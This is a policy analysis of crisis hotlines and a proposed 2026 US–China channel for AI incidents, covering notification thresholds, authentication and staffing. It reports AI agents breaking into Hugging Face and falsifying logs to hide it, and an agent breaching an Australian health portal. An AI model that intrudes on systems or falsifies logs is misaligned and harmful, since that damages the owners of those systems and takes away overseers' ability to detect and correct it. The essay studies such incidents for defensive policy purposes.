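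Existing crisis lines did not help on 9 March 2022, when India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It flew more than 100 kilometres past the border and landed near the town of Mian Channu. Nobody died. India said nothing publicly for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Pakistan's foreign ministry asked why India had not told Pakistan immediately. In August, after an inquiry, the Indian air force dismissed three officers for failing to follow procedures.

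The existing agreements did not clearly require India to call Pakistan. The two countries notify each other before testing ballistic missiles, but a BrahMos is a cruise missile and this launch was not a test. A 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons. The missile carried none, but Pakistan could not have known that during the flight, or whether more missiles would follow. India had a working line and a truthful explanation that would have calmed Pakistan. Even if Indian officers did not know at first what had happened, or did not have permission to admit it, that would not explain two days of silence.

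In May 2025 the line worked only after several days of fighting. Gunmen had killed 26 civilians in Indian-controlled Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed a Pakistan-based group, and the two countries struck each other's military bases between 6 and 10 May (Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*). India's director general of military operations, Rajiv Ghai, said afterwards that he had tried to explain India's first strikes to his Pakistani counterpart on 7 May, but that Pakistan had brusquely refused to talk.

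Business Today's *India, Pak agree to stop action on all fronts* (2025) gives India's account, in which the Pakistani director general called his Indian counterpart at 15:35 on 10 May and the two agreed to stop fighting. India's foreign ministry later said that Pakistan had asked for the call at 12:37 but had technical trouble connecting at first, and that the call then had to wait until 15:35, when the Indian general was free. Although both sides were willing to talk, the call took about three hours to arrange, while their forces were still fighting.

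President Donald Trump announced that American mediation had produced the ceasefire, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he and Vice President JD Vance had been in touch with leaders on both sides (Joles and Kuchay, 2025). India and the United States each had a reason to prefer their own version, since India has long rejected outside mediation with Pakistan and Trump wanted a diplomatic success. The two accounts are compatible, because American pressure may have persuaded the governments to stop, and the military line let two officers with authority over the fighting agree on the terms directly.

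The officers spoke again on 12 May for about 45 minutes and agreed to continue their weekly contacts, according to Aaj News' *Pakistan, India DGMOs establish first hotline contact* (2025). The call started about five hours late because Pakistan wanted to discuss subjects outside the officers' "military mandate", according to The Week's *‘Short, impolite’ chat* (2025). But the narrow mandate probably made the call possible, since neither officer had to discuss who should own Kashmir.

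### Politics or procedure

The table compares the main lines. Its authority entries show who can give a useful answer, often someone more senior than the person who picks up.

| Line | Staffing | Routine use | Authority to answer | Political willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow leaders' link | Day and night | Hourly tests | The leader | Both sides used it in the 1967 war |
| US–Russian risk reduction centres | Day and night | Tests every two hours when last reported, plus agreed notices | Duty officers for agreed notices, senior officials for other messages | Russia still sends launch notices but stopped most others |
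| US–China defence line | Not publicly known | Occasional scheduled calls | Senior officers and ministers, probably with leaders' approval | China refused the 2023 call |
| India–Pakistan military line | Staff at both army headquarters | Weekly contact | The two directors general, on military matters | India did not use it promptly in 2022, and both sides did on 10 May 2025 |

One view is that lines fail for political reasons. A government that wants to talk will find a way, and better equipment and longer manuals won't help if it doesn't want to. The India–Pakistan case supports this strongly. Pakistan refused a call on 7 May 2025 and asked for one on 10 May because its aims had changed. The line, the generals and the procedures were the same on both dates. India's silence in 2022 shows that even weekly practice does not make a government admit an embarrassing accident.

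China's behaviour fits this view too. In a 2023 paper on nuclear risk, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote, China demanded "the precedence of crisis prevention over crisis control" and accused unnamed states of creating crises while calling for lower nuclear risks. A government that thinks this way may believe a crisis line makes it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to its coast, which would give it a reason to keep the line unreliable.

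Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that procedure and habit also matter. In their view, a government needs someone who will quickly pick up a message and pass it to the right agencies. They say regular traffic ensures this and leads each side to trust that a message is genuine. They concede that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented a nuclear war, and that the number of notices does not prove that the risk has fallen. As a former official in charge of arms control, Gottemoeller has some stake in the institution.

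Their argument is strongest for failures that nobody intended. Norway and Russia were on good terms in 1995, but a notice went to the wrong ministry. In May 2025, technical trouble and a general's timetable held up a call that both sides wanted. In 2001, the Chinese officials who ignored Prueher's calls might have answered if a standing rule had let them confirm basic facts, such as that the American crew was alive, without waiting for instructions. Procedure can prevent these delays, although it can't make a hostile government cooperate.

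It also affects how willing officials must be to communicate. Wei would have had to discuss the balloon with the official whose forces had just shot it down, and refusing let China show its anger in public. A Russian officer who sends a launch notice fills in a form that nobody outside the two governments is likely to see. Moscow wins no political victory by sending the notice, but it would gain little by stopping and would make its own missile tests more dangerous. This may be why Russia has kept sending launch notices during the war in Ukraine, even though it stopped the New START notices in protest at American support for Kyiv. Russia had something to gain by stopping those because Washington valued the information.

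Routine works best for narrow, factual messages that benefit both sides. Political willingness matters more when a government has to admit a mistake, explain a deliberate act or speak to someone it wants to punish. Many emergencies involve both kinds of message. The 2022 missile accident called for an immediate notice that the launch was a mistake and no others would follow. The embarrassing questions about blame could have waited.

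Gottemoeller and Zhukov's paper shows that China can accept routine notices. China has an agreement with Russia on missile launch notifications, and under agreements of 1996 and 1997 it exchanges military data with Russia and three Central Asian states and accepts inspections near their shared borders. Gottemoeller and Zhukov also suggest that China is not used to routine communication without constant supervision from above, which may be true of its dealings with the United States. Given its other agreements, however, the main obstacle with Washington is more likely to be distrust than a lack of experience.

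## The US–China AI incident channel of 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Each government described it in one sentence in a list of summit results. By early December, neither appeared to have said which office would send or receive a warning, and there was no public sign that the channel was working.

### From Geneva to Washington

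The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A White House technology director and an acting State Department envoy led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

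Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser at the time, writes in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the session produced no significant results, although the two sides did identify critical areas of risk. He adds that the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. That statement was one sentence of principle, whereas a working incident channel would require agreement on many practical details.

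The two countries held no second round under Biden. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks. Asia Society mainly blames staffing, because the generalists who ran the Geneva talks had neither technical expertise nor authority over advanced models. But Donald Trump took office in January 2025, and his administration might have dropped Biden's talks regardless of who ran them.

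The subject came up again when Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors" (Domino Theory, *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*). He also said that the United States had to keep its lead over China, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

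China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue a few days later. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) describes a shared worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. Washington had not issued a matching statement when Asia Society published its analysis, which treats the silence as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready.

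By September the agenda had widened to include AI systems that act without orders. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A government that finds an American company's software inside its own systems will want to know whether anyone sent it there deliberately.

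Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met on 20 September, four days before the two presidents did. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described the planned meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump. The dialogue was part of wider consultations on economic and trade issues. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

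Bessent then told CNBC that he had agreed with He on a formal dialogue, including an emergency line for AI safety incidents. Bessent wanted the two governments to work out protocols for the main risks, such as runaway agents and non-state actors, as Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports. Bessent also said that OpenAI's management, not "a swarm of agents", was responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Holding the company responsible makes sense in domestic law, but another government may still expect the US government to answer for an American company's system.

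### What the two governments announced

The White House published its fact sheet on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, and China published its own account the next day. The wording in the table comes from ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes the AI passages from both documents.

| Point | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
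|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose of the talks | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Date when the channel opens | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Notification threshold | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
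| Endpoints and hours of staffing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Duty to warn or to reply | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Link to nuclear or military lines | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The two passages match almost clause by clause, so officials probably agreed on the text and let each side choose its own name for the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The ministry continued to write "artificial intelligence".

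Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human ability. Under that definition, the American text might not cover any incident so far. The White House clearly does not intend this, since it uses the term for AI in general. But a duty officer deciding whether an event qualifies would need a definition, and the two governments have not yet published one.

The dialogue and the channel are separate commitments, and only the dialogue has a deadline. The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out at the time that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. Even the short US–Soviet memorandum of 1963 committed both governments to keeping their line working.

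For now, an American official who wanted to warn China about a runaway AI agent would have to choose among the embassies, Bessent's own contacts and the defence line. The choice would be harder if the agent had got into a network that serves early-warning radars. ChinaTechNews' headline compares the channel to a nuclear hotline, but neither government has connected it with nuclear weapons or promised to answer. China refused the American call about the balloon in 2023, and it could refuse a call about an AI incident without breaking any commitment it made in September.

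The texts may contain little detail because Trump did not want more. Before the summit he wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China felt the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). An incident channel fits that position because it places no limits on any company or laboratory. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and that US officials had announced the incident line before the leaders met. The presidents therefore endorsed an arrangement that Bessent and He had already made.

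On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with the United States on AI an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Washington has shown no interest in a UN role. This disagreement need not affect a line for warnings unless the two sides wait to settle it first.

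### What Bessent added in November

Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

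EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he said either side should be able to use the channel to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. His statement is more informative than the September texts. "Serious" implies a threshold, although he did not say where it lies, and "prompt" implies that someone will be available to send and receive the message. "Its models" suggests that the country where a system was developed should give the warning.

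That last point is sensible for an accident, because the developer is usually the first to know what its system was meant to do. It fits other cases less well. For example, a criminal in a third country could download an open Chinese model and use it against an American hospital before anyone in China knew about it. The US government would then have more to report than China's. Bessent also said only that each side should be able to warn the other, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a duty to report in the Accidents Agreement of 1971.

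It is also unclear how far the work had progressed. In its Chinese-language report of the speech, the Russian state agency Sputnik says Washington and Beijing "are establishing" the channel, while ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) says the Americans hoped to build it with China. Both descriptions imply that the line did not yet have staff and equipment.

Bessent also expected the two sides to share best practices on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". That phrase resembles the promises about nuclear weapons, but he was talking about AI as a whole. Ten days later he described the more specific Trump–Xi understanding on military AI.

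The next talks could usefully cover model testing, because a government that tests a model before release is less likely to have to report an incident later. Gilad Abiri argued in an opinion piece for the Chinese news group Caixin that the talks should cover what developers must do before releasing a system.

But testing is also difficult to discuss. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark for advanced models' cyber abilities, so American officials cannot simply share their methods. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers want access to the systems they are asked to assess, which people in Washington may see as an attempt to get American technology. Officials could still compare general procedures, such as who runs a test and what happens when a model fails.

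### Whether the November round took place

Reports differed on when the next round would be. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, and The Korea Times took the American deadline to mean the Trump–Xi meeting there. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. But United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had confirmed a separate round for 27 November. It said officials were preparing the round under the trade consultation mechanism and had met online and in person to settle the agenda and participants.

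Caixin still described the next round as set for November in a caption published on 24 November, five days after the presidents met in Shenzhen. Their meeting therefore does not seem to have replaced the round, at least in the Chinese view. It is unclear whether the talks took place on 27 November, and neither government appears to have announced a result by early December. The two sides may have met quietly or postponed the round. The White House could also argue that the presidents' conversation satisfied its own text, which required only an "exchange" by November.

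None of the reports from Shenzhen mentions progress on the channel. Bloomberg's account, published in Mint as *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, refers to it only as the purpose of Bessent's earlier meetings with He. If the channel had opened, Bessent would have had good reason to say so when he listed the trip's achievements on television on 20 November. This evidence is indirect, but together with the lack of any announcement, it suggests that the channel was not yet operating.

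The next obvious opportunity to open the channel is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, where Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026. As of early December, there was no public sign that either government planned to do so there.

### A channel under finance and trade officials

The channel grew out of trade negotiations, and Bessent and He Lifeng lead both. Bessent has the president's authority to conduct the negotiations. He Lifeng is a member of the Politburo and oversees finance, domestic commerce and trade talks with the United States. Other officials could have led the channel. Diplomats and White House staff handled the Geneva talks of 2024, and Asia Society considers the State Department's arms control bureau the natural choice for questions about escalation.

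The channel's main advantage is access to the two leaders. Asia Society describes the Treasury as close to the president, and a warning that reaches Bessent could probably reach Trump within minutes if both were available. A mid-level American diplomat could not count on reaching Trump that quickly. He Lifeng's rank should help similarly, since lower-ranking Chinese officials may not dare to reply without instructions.

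Trade also gives the two sides reasons to keep meeting. At the September summit they put into operation a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade, which is to manage tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Officials who meet regularly know whom to call and can raise a problem with an AI system before it becomes a crisis.

But regular meetings differ from a staffed line. The US–Russian risk reduction centres work because duty officers are at their desks when a message arrives. Asia Society warns that Bessent's small staff will already have trouble coordinating with all the agencies that want to join the talks. The Treasury has not traditionally been important in AI policy, so its officials would need help to understand a technical warning.

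Most of the government's expertise in testing advanced models is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Bessent would therefore be relying on a department he has publicly blamed for failing to blacklist a company linked to possible chip smuggling. The White House removed CAISI's new leader after four days in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations for a time.

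China has no direct equivalent. Its nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions. The association does not test models itself, although several of its members do. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries between the people who understand the models and those who can make decisions. The channel is led by Bessent and He, who are decision-makers rather than technical experts.

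Neither man commands soldiers or runs an intelligence agency. If an AI agent entered a Chinese missile-warning network and China asked whether the United States had sent it, Bessent could not answer from his own knowledge. He would have to ask the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and perhaps the company that built the agent, and some of them might not want to tell him, let alone a Chinese official.

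He Lifeng would face a similar problem. Asia Society warns that China's formal negotiators may not control the institutions that matter most, and notes that the armed forces follow AI developments through a separate organisation under the Central Military Commission. A warning sent to He Lifeng might have to go through Xi, who heads the commission, before it reached the officers watching the radar.

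Melanie Sisson, a security scholar at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. The present arrangement's strength is its access to the leaders, but they would also need advice from military staff who had seen the same warning. The two armed forces are negotiating their own memorandum on crisis communication, and no public information links that work to the AI channel. Different offices in the same capital could therefore each receive only part of the relevant information.

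The channel is exposed to trade disputes. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent, China's contact for AI warnings, is therefore also a leading author of restrictions on China's AI industry.

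A China Daily editorial on 12 November accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. China could express the same complaint by refusing to attend a meeting or answer a message. The two countries have also extended their trade truce only until about 10 January 2027. If talks on a longer agreement break down, the governments could stop holding regular AI meetings at a time when they trust each other less.

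The trade track has held up fairly well so far. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen despite the new chip rule, and Chinese officials' strong interest in lower tariffs gives them a reason to keep talking to Bessent. Military talks are not obviously less vulnerable to political disputes. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue informed by the maritime safety talks between the two armed forces. They argue that such talks last when they are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides. But China cancelled the maritime meetings in 2022 over Taiwan, a dispute unrelated to safety at sea.

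On balance, finance and trade officials were well suited to obtaining the agreement but are poorly suited to operating the channel alone. The US–Russian cyber arrangements of 2013 had links for technicians, duty officers and senior officials. The AI channel so far links only senior officials. That would be enough for a slow dispute about a company's behaviour, but if an AI agent spread through networks overnight, they would have little time to find the right experts.

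### How much the relationship can support

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still sees value in talks that help each side understand the risks and build some confidence.

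McGuire's argument applies more strongly to limits on AI development than to an incident channel, because neither government has to slow development to send a warning. It still applies indirectly, because a government may have to reveal what a model can do, how it escaped its controls or how investigators detected it to explain an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the channel could remain useful during periods of tension, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

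Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on incidents that cause great physical or economic damage. His example is an AI system that accidentally launches a cyberattack and disables a hospital. Distance from military command matters less in such cases. The governments would most urgently need to identify the system responsible and work out how to stop it, and neither would gain much from delay.

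Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were already being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times. If American officials used the channel to make accusations about deliberate attacks, their Chinese counterparts might come to treat every message as an accusation, including a sincere question about an accident.

Other specialists also have modest expectations. Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, told Reuters that a way to share observations and jointly monitor incidents would be an important starting point. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic first step is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Asia Society expects a more complete arrangement to take at least one to two years of work.

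Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. The record of older hotlines supports this argument, at least for routine and factual messages. A first round that settled only a few names, telephone numbers and a date for a test call would therefore be more useful than its modest content suggests. Triolo thinks each government would also first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents to it.

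## What a working AI incident line would need

Before an official in Washington can warn Beijing about an escaped AI agent, someone has to notice that it has escaped and tell the government. The government then has to decide whether the event is serious enough to report. If it is, the government has to send a message that the other side can trust and that reaches the right experts and commanders. Both sides also have to agree when the incident is over. Neither government has said publicly how the AI incident channel would handle any of these steps.

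### From the company to the government

An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI took at least six weeks to discover the breach, in August, and at least another ten days to tell the Australian government, on 10 September. Even a perfect line between Washington and Canberra would not have helped for most of those 84 days, because OpenAI did not yet know about the breach.

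Hugging Face knew it had been attacked at least four days before OpenAI learned that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out about its agents' probable role until 20 July.

These are only two cases, and they are on record because someone eventually detected and disclosed them. Some agents may have broken into systems without anyone noticing, so typical delays could be longer.

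To detect an escape quickly, a company would have to record every connection its agents make to outside systems and keep the records where the agents can't edit them, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified logs. It would also need staff who can stop an agent at any hour and search the records when a foreign government asks about a particular attack. These measures would fail if someone had stolen the model or downloaded an open one, because the developer would not see what the agent was doing.

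Companies also need a reason to report what they find. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, a commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Al-Sayed (2026) notes that some of the recent break-ins became known only because companies reported them. She sees this as a basic difference from nuclear notifications, in which a government reports on its own weapons. The US government regulates AI companies lightly and has few ways of its own to detect problems inside them.

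A legal duty to report should start when a company has good reason to suspect an incident. If it started only when the company was certain, the company could delay reporting by keeping its investigation open. A 24-hour deadline would have shortened the Australian delay by at least nine days, but it would not have shortened the six weeks or more that passed before OpenAI noticed.

Companies might still keep quiet about a breach for fear of lawsuits. Legislators could bar courts from using a report filed promptly as evidence against the company, while leaving it liable for the breach itself. That would also partly answer Al-Sayed's worry that a line between governments will distract from the companies' responsibility.

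In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS, Karson and Koh concede that neither country has a mature domestic system for reporting AI incidents. China has, though, included AI security incidents in its 2025 national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Karson and Koh still want the two governments to start building the line now, because waiting for domestic systems to mature may take too long. They are probably right, since negotiating the line will also take time, but until companies report incidents quickly, most of the information shared over it will be out of date.

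### Which incidents to report

The two governments also need to agree on a notification threshold, which is how serious an incident has to be before one may or must warn the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count.

Proposals differ widely on what would count as an incident. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Karson and Koh define an AI incident much more narrowly, as one that endangers life or property in a way that requires an urgent, large-scale response.

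The Australian breach would meet Triolo's test but probably not theirs. A high bar keeps minor break-ins off the line, but it might also exclude the most dangerous case, an agent that sits quietly in a network carrying missile-warning data. Such an agent has not yet hurt anyone or broken anything, and the danger is in what the other government will think when it finds the agent.

Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides a military crisis involving AI into four phases: a system fails or a government decides to use it, the system acts, the action has an effect, and the harmed country responds. The best point for a mandatory notice is the second phase, when an agent enters a sensitive system in the other country. If governments had to report only effects, the warning about the quiet agent would come too late, and if they had to report every technical failure, duty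 officers would have far too much to read.

The rule could require a notice whenever an AI agent enters any government, military, satellite or telecommunications network in the other country, and leave other notices optional. These categories are broad because governments can't publish a list of sensitive systems without helping an attacker, and the sender may not know what a particular network is for. Satellite networks are included because a cyberattack on satellites or ground stations could compromise nuclear command, as Jiang (2026), a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, points out.

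Whether a government reports an incident should not depend on its cause. Karson and Koh would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels, and Sisson told VOA that accidents in AI research and deliberate attacks using AI are separate categories. But in the first hour, nobody may know whether an incident was an accident or an attack. If a duty officer had to settle the cause before sending a notice, the notice would arrive too late.

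### What to send first, and how to prove it is real

In September 2026, Jiang proposed a hotline that would let one government tell the other that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. In the first hour, "under investigation" may be the only one of these messages that an official can honestly send. It is still useful, because the other side learns that the sender knows about the problem and is working on it.

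Officials may be reluctant to send even that. Carla Freeman, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". American officials can also be slow if they have to clear a message with several agencies.

Both governments could avoid some of this delay by agreeing on a short form in advance, like the preauthorised notices that the US–Russian centres exchange. Al-Sayed thinks short, formatted messages would also help by forcing the two governments to settle technical and organisational questions before a crisis. Karson and Koh suggest starting from existing templates, such as the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents.

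The recipient also has to know that the message is genuine. AI software can now imitate a familiar voice, so a voice that sounds like Bessent's is weak evidence that he is calling. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who responded to Sisson in the same publication, wants both governments to promise never to use AI to simulate or manipulate each other's communications, and to agree on ways to verify text and voice messages.

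The line would be safest if it carried text messages with digital signatures. The sender's computer calculates the signature from the message and a secret key, and the recipient's computer checks it with a matching key. If anyone changes a word, the check fails. Embassies could exchange the keys beforehand, as they did with the code tapes for the Washington–Moscow line. Each message would also need a number and a time, so that an attacker could not record a genuine warning and send it again later.

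Officials could still discuss the incident by voice, as long as neither side acted on a call alone. Whoever received an unexpected call would hang up and ring back on a number agreed in advance. An officer could also send a short confirmation by a separate route, such as a second satellite link.

A digital signature proves which key signed a message, but not that the message is true or that the key hasn't been stolen. An AI agent that gained access to the line's computers might be able to sign a false warning, so these computers should not be connected to other networks. The recipient might also dismiss a real warning as a fake. Regular tests, like those on the Washington–Moscow line, would make this less likely.

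### Who has to be on duty

Each end of the line needs someone who can understand a technical warning at any hour. Triolo thinks the line would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators.

Each shift would need at least a duty officer, a translator and a technical analyst. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and training. Three posts would take about 15 people in each country, which either government could afford. The hard part would be finding analysts who understand advanced models and have clearance to see military information.

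After the first message, the analysts would have to find out which copies of the agent were still running, which accounts it had used and how to shut it out. The company that built the agent would have much of that knowledge. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the US government work closely with developers in its talks with China, for their expertise and to avoid accidentally revealing secrets, while keeping the companies' own interests in mind. For an incident line, each large company should have an engineer on call. A government analyst should check what the company says, since it may want to understate the incident.

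If the incident might affect nuclear command, the warning must also reach the country's leader and the officers who assess missile attacks. The duty officer should send it to both at the same time. If it had to go up through a ministry and back down through the armed forces, the warning centre might tell the leader that an attack was under way before the message arrived.

Both sides also need a way to declare the incident over. A closing message should state separately whether the sender has stopped the agent and whether investigators know why it escaped, since stopping it could take hours and explaining the escape could take months. If one side declared the incident over too early, a surviving copy of the agent might look like a second, deliberate attack. If neither side declared it over, forces that had gone on alert might stay on alert. Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue that includes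 a joint review after each incident, where the two governments could settle questions that take longer to answer.

### Military or civilian control

Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline because he expects automated exchanges in cyberspace to move too quickly for people to intervene. For example, one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake that response for an attack and retaliate.

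Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to run the line. They argue that political disputes disrupt military contacts more easily than civilian ones, and point out that the existing US–China defence line needs 48 hours' notice for a call. They suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with technical support from CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main AI regulator. They also consider putting the CAC in charge, so that warnings would reach technical experts sooner.

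In another IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren suggest separate military and civilian groups under one coordinating body. Existing defence channels would handle incidents involving military AI in the physical world. That makes sense for, say, a malfunctioning American drone swarm in the South China Sea, because the armed forces would know about it first and could explain what the drones were meant to do.

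For most other incidents, a civilian office with a military officer on every shift seems best. AI companies are more likely to report quickly to a civilian agency, and a civilian line might stay open during a dispute that stopped military talks. The officer would help because a civilian analyst may not recognise that an intrusion could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. The American risk reduction centre already combines civilian and military leadership, with a State Department director and, according to Karson and Koh, a senior military officer as deputy. China could choose a different arrangement, as Russia did by putting its counterpart of that centre in the defence ministry.

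### How much the line should cover

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and may help prevent accidental escalation. She stresses that it is not arms control, since it would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and it has no enforcement or verification.

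This modesty is an argument for a narrow incident line, because a government can join one without giving up much. But Lonergan also notes that China sees AI as a danger to both the ruling party's security and international security. Chinese officials might therefore want to report an American chatbot that spread political criticism in China, but American officials would not accept that as an incident.

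Karson and Koh would limit the line to technical facts about incidents that threaten both countries, such as criminals stealing a model or an agent that its developer can't control. They would keep attribution, intelligence and wider arguments about AI policy out of it. They also want both sides to exchange non-emergency messages regularly to keep the line working.

In 2024, Lawfare, a website on national security law, published an earlier and broader proposal for an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modelled on the US–Soviet accidents agreement of 1971. As well as reporting incidents, the two countries could notify each other before training very large AI models or deploying new military AI systems. These notices would give the duty officers regular work, but they would also show each country what its competitor was building. They would be hard to get in 2026, when both governments treat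 AI as a race.

Other proposals go beyond reporting and would limit what governments may do with AI. According to The Straits Times, Sisson argued in September 2026 that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed banning AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously and from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons. He also called for protecting energy, finance and healthcare systems, and for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use the same words for different levels of automation.

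Kahl would go further by having both countries promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command. Under Sisson's rule, a president could still order such an attack. Kahl's version is better for an incident line. If both governments had made this promise, an AI agent found in a warning network would be either an accident or a violation, and the recipient would not have to wonder whether it was a permitted operation. Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals, and neither could easily verify that the other was keeping any of these promises.

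CATALINK, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, aims to build a resilient global communications system that helps prevent or contain conflict, according to the institute's website. Existing crisis lines might not survive a direct attack or the wider effects of a major war. An escaped AI agent might also damage the telecommunications networks that governments need to discuss the incident.

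A resilient link would need several independent routes, such as cable, satellite and radio, so that a message could still get through if one failed. It would also have to work for more than two countries. Even with CATALINK, countries would need an agreed procedure to establish who must send a warning and to ensure that someone reads it.

### One hour with an escaped agent

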